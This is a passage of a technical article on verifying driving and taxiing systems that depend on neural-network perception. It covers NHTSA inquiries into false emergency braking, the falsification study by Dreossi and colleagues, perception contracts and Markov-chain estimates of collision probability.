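In *NHTSA Complaint #11524587*, a report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the driver of a 2023 Freightliner truck describes passing under an overpass on an open road. The collision warning sounded and the truck briefly braked as hard as it could. Nobody was hurt, but the driver thought a vehicle behind would probably have hit the truck.

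The distance to the obstacle ahead has no role in this case, because there isn't one. What matters is the distance to the vehicle behind. A specification for false alarms might be

G (hard braking ⇒ collision threatens)

where the engineer has to define both terms, for instance as a deceleration above 4 m/s² and a time to collision below 3 seconds. The optimistic detector is again perfect. The pessimistic one now reports an obstacle in every frame although the road is clear. The car violates the specification wherever the controller allows the camera to trigger hard braking by itself. If the camera can only trigger a warning, the region is empty.

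That specification treats every needless emergency stop as equally bad. To find the dangerous ones, an engineer can instead require that the car behind never hits the braking car. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s and brake equally hard, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car behind covers 37.5 metres before it starts braking, and then needs the same braking distance as the car in front. It therefore hits the braking car if the gap is less than 37.5 metres. At a gap of 20 metres, it hits at a relative speed of 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

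A short false alarm does much less harm. If the follower repeats whatever the car in front does, 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by

gap lost = speed lost × reaction time.

This gives 37.5 metres for a complete stop from 25 m/s, and 6 metres for half a second of braking at 8 m/s², which reduces the speed by 4 m/s. In this simple model, longer false alarms are never safer than shorter ones, so the perfect detector and the always-alarming one bracket the real one. Real followers vary more, and a loaded truck that can brake at only 5 m/s² would need a gap of about 61 metres behind a car that brakes to a halt at 8 m/s².

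The region for misses and the region for false alarms therefore cover different situations. In the table, which uses the same car on a dry road, a "miss" means the camera does not detect an obstacle 80 metres ahead until the radar does, and a "false alarm" means the car brakes to a halt on a clear road.

| Speed | Vehicle behind | Result of a miss | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | none | stops on radar | needless stop |
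| 15 m/s | 15 m away | stops on radar | rear collision |
| 25 m/s | none | collision ahead | needless stop |
| 25 m/s | 20 m away | collision ahead | rear collision |

This bears on how the controller should use the camera. A detector usually produces a score, and the controller treats a score above some threshold as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. If the score is the probability p that an obstacle is present, braking is the better choice when the expected harm of a miss, p × M, exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm, (1 − p) × F. That gives

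threshold = F / (F + M).

At 15 m/s with a car close behind, a miss does almost no harm because the radar will detect what the detector missed, so M is near zero and the threshold should be close to 100 per cent. At 25 m/s with nobody behind, F is small, so the threshold should be low. At 25 m/s with a car 20 metres behind, either error can cause a serious collision. If an engineer judges a miss to be four times as harmful as a false alarm in that case, the threshold is 20 per cent.

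A single fixed threshold is a compromise between these cases, but varying it requires a rear-facing sensor and reliable scores. A score of 20 per cent has to mean that an obstacle is there about one time in five, which a neural network's raw score does not guarantee. Changing the threshold during a run can also make the controller lose an obstacle it had already found, as in the flicker example. Choosing thresholds this way requires measuring misses and false alarms separately, because a single error rate does not show the trade-off between them.

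### False braking on the road

One current US inquiry into AEB false alarms concerns trucks made by Daimler Truck North America. NHTSA opened it in May 2023 after 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks (NHTSA, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2023). Some drivers said the truck braked briefly and lightly, and others said it came to a full stop in a traffic lane. In a test by the agency, one of the trucks braked hard for a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in the road. Daimler replied that the test did not represent real driving.

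In October 2025 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. The inquiry covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. According to the agency's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), investigators had by then reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the problem. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by five miles per hour.

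By the formula above, a follower with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds loses about 3.4 metres of the gap when the vehicle ahead slows by five miles per hour. If Daimler is right, most of these events are dangerous only to a vehicle following very closely, and the crashes probably come from the rarer long brake applications or from very small gaps. The reports aren't enough to confirm this. About 7 per cent of them involve a crash, but drivers are much more likely to report a false alarm that ends in a crash than one that merely startles them, so the proportion for all false alarms must be lower.

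In a more informative comparison, the agency found that three versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates, while Wabco's OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. The roads and trucks were presumably much alike, so the difference suggests that the design of the braking system has a large effect on false alarms. The comparison does not show whether OnGuard's lower rate comes with more misses.

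The agency has since asked for data that would help to answer that. In a letter of 27 April, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Daimler for any requirements on the false-alarm rate and for the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. It also asks for the thresholds at each stage of braking and how the system handles false targets. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. The article also mentions drivers' accounts of trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve.

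NHTSA has closed a larger inquiry into unexpected braking, which covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints made directly to the agency and about 25,900 incidents from all sources, with no crashes. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026 after Tesla updated its software, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026).

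*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) explains that the braking in the Tesla case came from cruise control and the company's driver-assistance features, although the case is often cited as evidence about AEB. It is still a useful comparison. Drivers reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour at motorway speeds, and no car came to a complete stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a following driver loses between 7 and 13 metres of gap, which is less than most drivers leave at those speeds. The absence of crashes is what we would expect if most of these events lay outside the region for false alarms.

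False alarms can also come from faults outside the learned detector. In November 2026 Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks because their radar could mistake objects in the left lane for vehicles ahead. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the software failed to save a setting and fell back on a default value that placed the radar further left than it really was. Paccar had received eight reports, none involving an injury, and estimated that 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks had the fault. An analysis that, like the worked example here, varies only the camera's output and assumes a faultless radar would miss this fault.

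## How did the first study search the region, and what did it find?

The region of uncertainty consists of combinations of speed and distance, but a detector takes pictures as input. To find a dangerous error, an engineer has to generate pictures a camera might take at, say, 25 mph and 40 metres, run the detector on them, and simulate whether the car stops or crashes. Dreossi and colleagues built a program that does this and tried it on two simulated cars, one approaching a stationary car and the other approaching a cow.

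### The algorithm

The program has two parts. The falsifier simulates the vehicle. The machine learning analyser runs the network on pictures and simulates no vehicle at all. They take turns:

1. The falsifier calculates U⁺ with a perfect detector and U⁻ with an always-wrong one.
2. It removes U⁻ from U⁺, which leaves the region of uncertainty.
3. The program translates the region into pictures. For a start at 40 metres, these are the pictures in which the obstacle appears 40 metres away.
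4. The analyser runs the network on a sample of these pictures and collects the ones it gets wrong.
5. The falsifier runs the full model, with the real network in place, at the speeds and distances that go with those pictures.

A negative robustness value in step 5 means the program has found a system-level counterexample, an input on which the whole car fails. If every run is safe, the program updates the region and goes back to testing pictures. It stops when it finds a crash or runs out of time.

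The division saves effort because classifying a picture is much cheaper than simulating a drive.

They used Breach, a toolbox their own group had developed, as the falsifier. Breach uses the yes-or-no form of the specification to map the safe sets and the robustness value to look for crashes. A falsifier only has to run the vehicle model and record what happens, so the model can include parts whose inner workings only the supplier knows. Newer tools keep this advantage. For example, *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) introduces FlexiFal, which relies only on recorded runs.

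### Three numbers for a picture

The analyser takes its pictures from a generator that pastes a car onto a picture of a desert road. The generator has three settings, each between 0 and 1, which move the car from left to right, move it from near to far, and change the brightness from dark to bright. The settings (0, 0, 0), for example, give a dark picture of a nearby car on the left. The three settings determine all 1,800,000 numbers that make up the picture.

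The generator puts a car in every picture, so no one has to label the pictures by hand, and an answer of "no car" is always an error. The drawback is that a search of these pictures can find misses but never false alarms. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) used a similar generator to analyse networks that classify cars.

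In this study, the user wrote the rule that connects the settings to the vehicle model by turning a starting distance into a depth setting. Four published pairs fit a simple version of this rule, in which the distance is 200 metres times the setting: 0.2 goes with 40 metres, 0.225 with 45, 0.28 with 56 and 0.0244 with 4.88. The vehicle model records only how far ahead the obstacle is, so the engineer can vary the sideways position and the brightness at any starting distance.

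This hand-made rule is a weak point. If the pasted car at setting 0.2 is really the size of a car 60 metres away, a miss there is poor evidence of what the network would do at 40 metres. Dreossi and colleagues note that a simulator or an image renderer could replace the rule, because it draws the picture from the obstacle's actual position. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) later presented a toolkit built around simulation guided by formal models.

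### Spreading the samples

The possible combinations of the three settings form a cube, and the analyser can try only a limited number of points in it. Points chosen at random clump and leave gaps. Dreossi and colleagues used Halton sequences and lattices, which spread the points more evenly.

A Halton sequence gets each coordinate by writing the point's number in some base, reversing the digits and putting them after the point. The number 6 is 110 in base 2. Reversed, this is 011, and 0.011 in base 2 is

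0/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375.

The first seven numbers give 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.875, so each new value falls between two earlier ones or between an earlier one and the edge. The three coordinates usually use bases 2, 3 and 5, because if they all used base 2 they would be equal and every point would lie on one diagonal of the cube. The number 6 is 20 in base 3, which becomes 0.02 in base 3, or 2/9. It is 11 in base 5, which becomes 0.11 in base 5, or 0.24 in decimal. The sixth point is therefore (0.375, 0.222, 0.24), which gives a rather dark picture of a car slightly left of centre and about 44 metres away.

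A lattice spreads its points by repeated steps of fixed size. In one common lattice of N points, point i has the coordinates i/N, the fractional part of i√2 and the fractional part of i√3. For N = 300 and i = 58, 58√2 is 82.0244 and 58√3 is 100.4589, so the coordinates are 0.1933, 0.0244 and 0.4589. The lattice search found an isolated error at these coordinates in one of the networks.

Evenly spaced samples can still miss a patch of errors. A thousand points spread through the cube are about 0.1 apart, so a patch much smaller than that in every direction can lie between them. Along the depth axis, 0.1 corresponds to 20 metres.

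The samples also covered the whole cube, which by the 200-metre rule extends far beyond 60 metres, the longest starting distance in the vehicle study. Only about 150 of 1,000 evenly spread points would show the car between 30 and 60 metres away, where the camera matters. This is a little odd, because step 3 of the algorithm is meant to narrow down the pictures before the network classifies them. Limiting the depth setting to between 0.15 and 0.3 would have put nearly seven times as many samples between 30 and 60 metres.

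### A stand-in for the network

The samples give the network's answer at only 1,000 points, so the analyser estimates its answer elsewhere with a much simpler function, which interpolates linearly between nearby samples. For example, if the network finds the car at a sideways position of 0.3 and misses it at 0.5, with the other settings unchanged, the function gives a value halfway between "car" and "no car" at 0.4. Plotting these values over the road produces a map of where the network is likely to miss a car.

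The analyser tests the stand-in by generating new pictures and counting how often the stand-in's output differs from the network's. If the outputs differ on more than a chosen share of the pictures, the analyser adds more samples and tries again.

Dreossi and colleagues did this for two general-purpose image classifiers, AlexNet (2012) and Inception-v3 (2015), both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 300 random pictures, the stand-in was wrong on 26 for AlexNet (an error rate of 0.0867) and 52 for Inception-v3 (0.1733).

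These error rates measure how closely the stand-in imitates each network, not how often the network itself is wrong. A network that missed every car would be easy to imitate, and its stand-in would have an error rate of zero. Inception-v3 recognised more of the generated cars than AlexNet did, even though its stand-in had the higher error rate.

This is probably because their errors were distributed differently. AlexNet tended to recognise cars near the left or right edge of the range and miss those in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data included too few pictures of cars there. Interpolation reproduces a large block of errors like this well, but it reproduces isolated errors badly, and Inception-v3 made at least one isolated error among correct answers.

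The stand-in only helps choose which pictures to try. The full simulation uses the real network, so an error in the stand-in can waste a run or make the search miss a crash, but it can't produce a false counterexample.

### A stationary car and a dim picture

The vehicle model was built in Simulink, an engineering simulation program. It combined a four-speed automatic transmission with the braking controller and 30-metre radar described at the start. The car started at a speed of 0 to 40 mph, 0 to 60 metres from a stationary car that it had to avoid touching.

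The border of the pessimistic safe set was a vertical line on a chart with speed on the horizontal axis. The car crashed from every starting distance beyond 30 metres when its speed was above a certain value, and always stopped when it was slower. The earlier worked example has the same pattern because, without the camera, the car always reacts at the edge of the radar's range.

Dreossi and colleagues picked a starting speed of 25 mph and a starting distance of 40 metres from the region of uncertainty. AlexNet's map showed that it missed the car in dim pictures (brightness 0.2) when the car's sideways position was between 0.4 and 0.5. They therefore generated a dim picture with the car at 0.5 and ran the full model. The run ended in a collision, with a robustness value of −24.60. The table gives this run and seven others.

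| Starting speed | Starting distance | Sideways position in the picture | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | 0.5 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 0.5 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.5 | −24.38 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 1.0 | 9.09 | no collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.0 | 12.41 | no collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | not stated | 7.40 | no collision |
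| 25 mph | 45 m | not stated | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | not stated | 9.93 | no collision |

As before, a positive value is the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle, in metres, and a negative value is how far the car went past the obstacle.

The best evidence that the network caused the collisions comes from the two runs in which the researchers moved the car sideways. When they changed only the car's position in the picture and kept the speed, distance, brightness, controller and brakes the same, the collision disappeared. On a real road, moving the car to the edge might take it out of the way, but the vehicle model has no lanes and counts only the distance ahead, so the change must have come from the network's output.

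The three collisions probably stem from one weakness, which is that AlexNet performs poorly on a dimly lit car in the middle of the road. All three involve the same network, background, brightness and sideways position, and their distances differ by only 16 metres.

The last three rows are candidates that did not lead to a crash. The published chart labels them benign misclassifications, which is hard to reconcile with the vertical border. If the camera misses the obstacle until the radar finds it, a car at 28 mph should do no better than one at 25 mph, and the extra starting distance should not help. Yet the car crashed from 25 mph and 40 metres, and avoided the obstacle from 28 mph and 50 metres with almost 10 metres to spare. The simplest explanation is that the network recognised the obstacle in time to brake in those three runs. The paper doesn't state which pictures the runs used, so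 they are weak evidence that a miss in the region can be harmless.

A better example of a harmless error came from Inception-v3. At the isolated error (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), the network failed to recognise a car 4.88 metres ahead. At that distance the radar had already found the obstacle, so the controller did not need the camera. The simulated car crashed from every starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, as it did with a perfect detector. Someone testing the network alone would probably still rank this error among its worst.

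In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues show a picture in which Inception-v3 makes an error with a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road. They describe the car as close enough to be potentially dangerous. If this is the same picture, the simulation does not support that description.

### Why didn't the radar prevent the collisions?

The collision at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) is surprising. In the earlier worked example, the brakes take hold after half a second and slow the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road. With those brakes, the car needs 13.4 metres to stop. The radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres, so the car should stop with more than 16 metres to spare even if the camera misses the obstacle completely.

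At 40 mph, the highest speed in the study, the same car needs 28.9 metres, still less than 30. With those brakes, the region of uncertainty would be empty throughout the study's range, and no network error could cause a collision. The modelled car must therefore brake much more weakly or much later than an ordinary one.

The runs from 4.88 metres support the same conclusion, and the camera plays no role in them. At 4 mph, about walking pace, an ordinary car stops in just over a metre, but in these runs the modelled car hits the obstacle.

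Weak brakes alone do not explain these results. The candidates included a start at 24 mph and 35 metres, so the car presumably could not stop from that speed on radar alone. Braking at a little under 1.9 m/s² would explain that. But it would also stop the car from 4 mph in about a metre, and from 25 mph the car would run only 2 or 3 metres past the obstacle, not 24.6.

A long delay fits better. A car covers 4.88 metres in 2.7 seconds at 4 mph, and the last 30 metres in the same time at 25 mph. If the controller waits about that long after it first receives a detection of the obstacle, perhaps in warning mode to give the driver time to react, both cars reach the obstacle before the brakes have slowed them much. The three collisions look like runs with hardly any braking, since each car covered the distance it would have travelled in 5.7 or 5.8 seconds at its starting speed. In the five runs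 without a collision, a delay of 1.9 to 2.6 seconds followed by ordinary braking would account for the gaps.

This is a reconstruction from a few published numbers, and another combination of brakes and thresholds might also produce them. The paper's description of the case study omits the braking force, delay and thresholds for the four modes. Settling the question would require inspecting the Simulink model.

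The collisions are still real failures of the modelled system, because a different picture prevents them. But if the delay is the cause, cutting it to half a second would also prevent them, without any change to AlexNet. The region of uncertainty shows where the detector's output matters given the present controller, brakes and radar. That doesn't mean the detector is the best part to improve, and an engineer who saw the region and went straight to retraining the network would overlook an easier repair.

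The negative robustness values are also a poor measure of how bad each crash was. The lowest, −24.60, is for the slowest of the three cars. The car that started at 31 mph has a slightly higher value, although it would have hit the obstacle harder if none of the cars braked much. A search for the lowest value will therefore not necessarily find the most violent collision.

### A cow in a driving simulator

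The journal version of the paper adds a study with moving pictures. Dreossi and colleagues adapted a driving simulator from Udacity, an online school, so that the car steered along a fixed route and an eight-layer network controlled the brakes. The network sorted the camera's pictures into "cow" and "not cow", and the car braked to a stop whenever the result was "cow".

The researchers trained the network on 800 pictures of the road, some with cows and some without, and validated it on another 200. The network classified 95 per cent of the validation pictures correctly, so it got about 10 wrong.

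The three settings this time were the cow's sideways position (up to 4 metres either way), the direction it faced and the strength of the red in the picture. The researchers sampled the cube of possible settings with a Halton sequence and with a regular grid. Both samples contained a cluster of errors in the same corner, and one also contained an isolated error elsewhere. When they ran the simulator with the misclassified pictures, the car hit the cow in most cases. They don't report the number of runs, starting speeds or robustness values, so it is unclear how often the errors were harmless or why.

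The cluster matters more than the 95 per cent. As the car approaches, the cow gets larger in the picture, but its position on the road, the way it faces and the colour of the light hardly change. If these put the cow in the bad corner of the cube, the network may well miss it in frame after frame. The misses would then be far from independent, which is the problem described earlier. Later, adding such pictures to the training set lowered the impact speed but did not prevent the collision.

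The researchers searched the full model directly here, without calculating a region of uncertainty. The pessimistic analysis would probably have added little. This car brakes only when the network reports a cow, so with an always-wrong detector it would never brake for one, and U⁻ would contain almost no environment with a cow in the car's path. The optimistic analysis would have been more useful, because it would have identified starting conditions from which the car would hit the cow even with a perfect network.

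The specification is flawed because it only requires the distance between the positions of the car and the cow to stay above zero. If each position is a point at the centre of the body, the car can hit the cow while the two points are still a metre or two apart, and the run passes. A margin that allows for the size of both bodies would fix this. The example in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* requires a distance of at least 2 metres.

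### How much work did the region save?

In the Simulink study, the region lay beyond 30 metres and, judging by the slowest candidate, above about 24 mph. Searching only this region means covering roughly a fifth of all combinations of speed and distance.

The picture generator simplified the search far more, because it replaced 1,800,000 numbers with three. The starting distance fixes one of these, the depth, so a run has only four free numbers: speed, distance, sideways position and brightness. Trying ten values of each takes 10,000 runs, and a fast simulator could work through them all. The region is therefore convenient but not essential with a generator this simple. It becomes more valuable when each run takes minutes or the pictures have dozens of settings. Dreossi and colleagues did not run an ordinary search on the same model for comparison, so the actual saving is unknown.

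The generator also limits how well the counterexamples apply to real roads, because it shows only one car pasted onto one empty desert road. The edges of the pasted image may look unnatural, which could make the car harder for the network to recognise than a real car in the same place. But the empty background may also make the task easier than it would be on a real street with parked cars and shadows. The share of generated pictures in which the network misses the car is therefore not an estimate of how often it would miss a car in traffic.

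The particular errors also don't carry over to current systems. AlexNet and Inception-v3 are old image-recognition networks, and neither was designed for driving. The algorithm uses only a network's answers, so an engineer could substitute a newer detector. Replacing the pictures would be harder, because a car pasted onto a still photograph represents only camera input. Dreossi and colleagues point out that real vehicles combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that an analysis would have to handle continuous streams from all of them.

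## What replaces the perfect and always-wrong detectors when real error rates are known?

The borders of the region of uncertainty don't depend on how often the detector misses obstacles. On a dry road at 25 m/s, the region covers every starting distance from 51.6 metres to the camera's limit of 120 metres, whether the detector misses one obstacle in a million or one in two. The pessimistic analysis assumes a detector that misses every obstacle, which is worse than any a manufacturer would sell.

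The problem is worse when no other sensor can take over. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet. In the paper's model, the plane never leaves the taxiway if perception is perfect, but if perception can be arbitrarily wrong, the plane can leave even when it starts near the centre line and points straight ahead. The region of uncertainty therefore includes ordinary taxiing, and an engineer learns from it only that safety depends on the network.

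Test results for the real detector can narrow the region of uncertainty in several ways. An engineer can work out how much error the car tolerates in each state and count how often the detector exceeds it. The engineer can also put the measured error rates into a model and calculate the probability of a collision, or find a limit that the errors rarely exceed and calculate everywhere the car could go if they stay below it.

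### How much error can the car tolerate?

A perception contract sets a bound on perception error for each state, such that the closed loop stays safe if the errors stay within those bounds. A simple example is the deadline for detection, which is 51.6 metres for a car at 25 m/s on a dry road.

Contracts become more useful when the detector also reports a distance. Suppose the controller brakes once the camera reports an obstacle at 60 metres or less. When the obstacle is 90 metres away, an overestimate of any size is harmless, because the car doesn't need to brake yet. At 52 metres, an overestimate of 8 metres is still safe, because the camera reports 60 and the car stops with 0.4 metres to spare. But if the camera always overestimates by 9 metres, the car starts braking at 51 metres and hits the obstacle. An average error over all distances would hide the difference between harmless and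 dangerous overestimates.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed a way to calculate such contracts. Write x for the vehicle's state, z for the network's estimate, g for the controller and f for the vehicle's motion. Then

next state = f(x, g(z)).

The estimate z depends on the state and on surroundings such as the light and the road surface, but nobody can write down how. Hsieh and colleagues therefore replace the network with a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each state x. They choose a set I of acceptable states and require that, for every x in I and every z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in I. A vehicle that starts in I and receives only permitted estimates can never leave I.

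To build M, the method divides the states into cells and fits a linear formula in each cell to predict the network's estimate from the true value. This formula captures the network's usual bias. An optimisation program then finds the smallest departure from the prediction that would make the vehicle break the requirement. M(x) contains every estimate that is closer to the prediction than this smallest departure.

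This proves that the vehicle is safe with M in place of the network. For the real vehicle to be safe as well, M(x) would have to contain every estimate the network can produce, and nobody can prove that for a large network. Hsieh and colleagues instead run the network on test pictures from each cell and measure the share of estimates that fall within M(x), which they call the precision.

The method was tested on a simulated electric cart that follows a 4-metre-wide lane at 2.8 m/s. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, estimates the cart's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle at which it points. The tracking error, which combines the two, was required never to grow from one tenth of a second to the next. The pictures showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

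With the finest division, into 160 cells, the precision was above 90 per cent in several cells but close to zero around the middle of the lane. A cart there that is pointing straight ahead is in hardly any danger. Its tracking error is nearly zero and can only grow, so almost any mistake breaks the requirement. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the low precision in the middle disappeared. It remained in two corners of the chart, which contain the truly unsafe states.

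Precision is the share of individual pictures that give an estimate within the contract, but a vehicle needs a long series of acceptable estimates. Precision is therefore not a probability of safety, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as one. At 95 per cent precision and ten estimates a second, the chance that all 30 estimates in three seconds are within the contract is only 21 per cent, if they are independent. But one estimate outside the contract may only make the cart drift slightly for a tenth of a second.

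The precision also depends on the choice of test pictures. When Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, it rose in the same cells although the network had not changed. Sampling adds further doubt. For N pictures, the true precision is at least

measured precision − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with a confidence of 1 − δ. With 300 pictures and 90 per cent confidence, the engineer has to subtract 6.2 percentage points. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so as many as 16 of the 160 bounds could be wrong on average.

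### Assumptions that cover every possible network

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive requirements on the network without using any images. They first check that the plane is safe with perfect perception, so any remaining danger must come from perception errors. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states, much like the earlier calculation that allowed every possible output. The result is the weakest assumption, which describes all the output sequences that keep the plane safe. Within the model, the plane is safe with a given network exactly when the network satisfies this assumption.

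The program can also turn the result into a rule for each state. In the simplest model, the plane's position is left, centre or right and its heading is left, straight or right, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the plane is on the right and heading further right, the controller must turn left, and only three of the nine outputs make it do so. One is correct, one gets only the position wrong by reporting the plane as centred, and one gets only the heading wrong by reporting it as straight. Either error alone is harmless, but if the network makes both at once, the controller doesn't turn and the plane leaves the taxiway.

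If the plane is actually on the right and heading straight, six of the nine outputs are safe, but an ordinary accuracy score would count five of those six as errors.

The calculation also works for finer models. With 303 possible outputs, it took 82 seconds. The assumption had 301 states, while the model of the plane and its controller had 92,709.

The assumption is harder to check while the plane is moving, because the plane's true position is then unknown. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a stricter version that uses only the network's estimates. They measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 pictures and calculated the probability that it would violate this version during a run. That probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Many of these violations would be false alarms, because the stricter version also rules out outputs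 that are safe in the plane's actual position.

### From a confusion matrix to a collision probability

A contract does not show how likely an accident is if the network sometimes breaks it. To estimate that, an engineer can start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each output in each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives α(s, y), the estimated probability of output y in state s. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

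P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, y) over all outputs y that lead from s to s′.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state.

A small chain models the car travelling at 25 m/s on a dry road when an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead. It divides the distance up to the deadline into three bands: 100 to 84 metres, 84 to 68 and 68 to 52. To keep the arithmetic short, the controller checks the camera only once in each band, at the near end. Since the car needs 51.6 metres to stop, a detection at any of the three checks prevents the collision. If the camera misses the obstacle at all three, the radar detects it too late. The miss rates in the table are illustrative.

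| Check at | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed, day and night pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 m | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| 68 m | 4% | 50% | 27% |
| 52 m | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |
| Collision probability | 0.004% | 12% | 1.9% |

By day, the probability of a collision is 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.01, or 4 in 100,000. If the controller instead brakes only after two detections in a row, to avoid false alarms, a miss at 68 metres always leads to a collision, as does a detection at 68 metres with misses on either side. The probability by day rises to 4.1 per cent, about a thousand times higher, with the same detector. A real controller checks far more often, so requiring two detections would raise its collision probability much less.

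The last column is for a single confusion matrix that pools day and night pictures. If half of all approaches happen at night, the true overall probability is the average of 0.004 and 12 per cent, which is 6 per cent. The pooled chain gives only 1.9 per cent because it treats the light as random at every check, as if the car could be in the dark at 84 metres and in daylight at 68. An approach that begins in the dark usually stays dark, so misses tend to occur in the same approach.

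Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that the TaxiNet network estimated a plane's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. When the plane was near the centre line and pointing straight, the network's most common output in bright light was the correct one. In the dark, it reported a plane turned to one side 621 times and gave the correct heading only 499 times. A controller that repeatedly receives the same wrong heading will steer the plane away from the centre.

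They built separate chains for bright and dark conditions, and a pooled one for comparison. The table gives the probability that the plane strays too far from the centre line or turns too far within 40 time steps. The plane has at least a 90 per cent probability of starting near the centre line and pointing straight.

| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
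| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| pooled | pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled result is about ten times too high for a plane that taxis only in good light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. An engineer who saw only that result might try to improve the whole system, even though a rule against taxiing in the dark would remove most of the risk.

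The same calculation gives a failure probability for each starting state, which makes it a natural replacement for the region of uncertainty. The engineer chooses an acceptable probability of failure and marks the starting states that meet it, instead of asking whether the detector could matter. With a limit of 5 per cent, seven of the plane's 15 starting states qualify for 40 steps in bright light. In the dark, none qualifies even for 20 steps, and the lowest failure probability is 26.5 per cent.

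Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for cases where nobody knows the order of bright and dark periods in advance. If the probability of failure in each 20-step period is at most ε, then after k periods it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The rule requires a condition on the plane's position that still holds at the end of each period in which the plane has not failed. The researchers found one with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of light and dark. After five periods the bound on the probability of failure is already 84 per cent, so it is of little use for long runs. They also advise caution about the absolute numbers because their model of the plane is coarse.

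A confusion matrix from a small test set can also understate the miss rate. If the detector missed none of 100 obstacles in one band, the chain uses a miss rate of zero and rules out a collision. The widened confidence intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues, described earlier, avoid this by turning the chain into an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability is a range.

### Misses that last

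In the small braking chain, the camera's result at 68 metres does not depend on whether it missed the obstacle at 84 metres. A perception error model describes the errors directly, without modelling the pictures or the network that produced them, and can include such a dependence. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have used such models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. Those researchers argue that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the important features of the errors.

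Yan and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In their model, perception switches at random between a normal state and a misdetection. During a misdetection, the controller has no distance reading, only a noisy estimate of the relative speed. In the normal state it has both, with less noise. In their first set of tests, misdetections last a quarter of a second on average and normal periods two seconds, so misdetections take up about 11 per cent of the time.

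Applied to emergency braking, these numbers show how much the duration of misses matters. For a car approaching at 25 m/s from 100 metres, the chance that a misdetection is under way at the start and lasts the full 1.94 seconds to the deadline is

0.111 × e^(−4 × 1.94) = 0.000047,

or about 1 in 21,000. If the detector missed 11 per cent of frames independently, the chance of missing all 58 frames would be about 1 in 10^55. Both detectors have the same miss rate.

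Yan and colleagues used their model to design a controller and to prove a limit on its average squared error, which combines errors in spacing and relative speed. A limit on the average still allows occasional large errors. If the limit were 1, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the chance that the spacing is wrong by 5 metres or more at a given moment could be as high as 1 in 25. The proof also assumes that the car ahead drives at a constant speed.

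In simulations, the controller did well even outside that assumption. In the hardest test, the lead car's speed varied and the system missed it about 43 per cent of the time. Three other controllers failed to keep a stable distance, with collisions about 4 and 7 seconds into the run, while the new controller stayed stable. However, its designers had given it the exact misdetection rates and amount of noise, which they note may change with weather, traffic and light on a real road.

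### Error limits for whole runs

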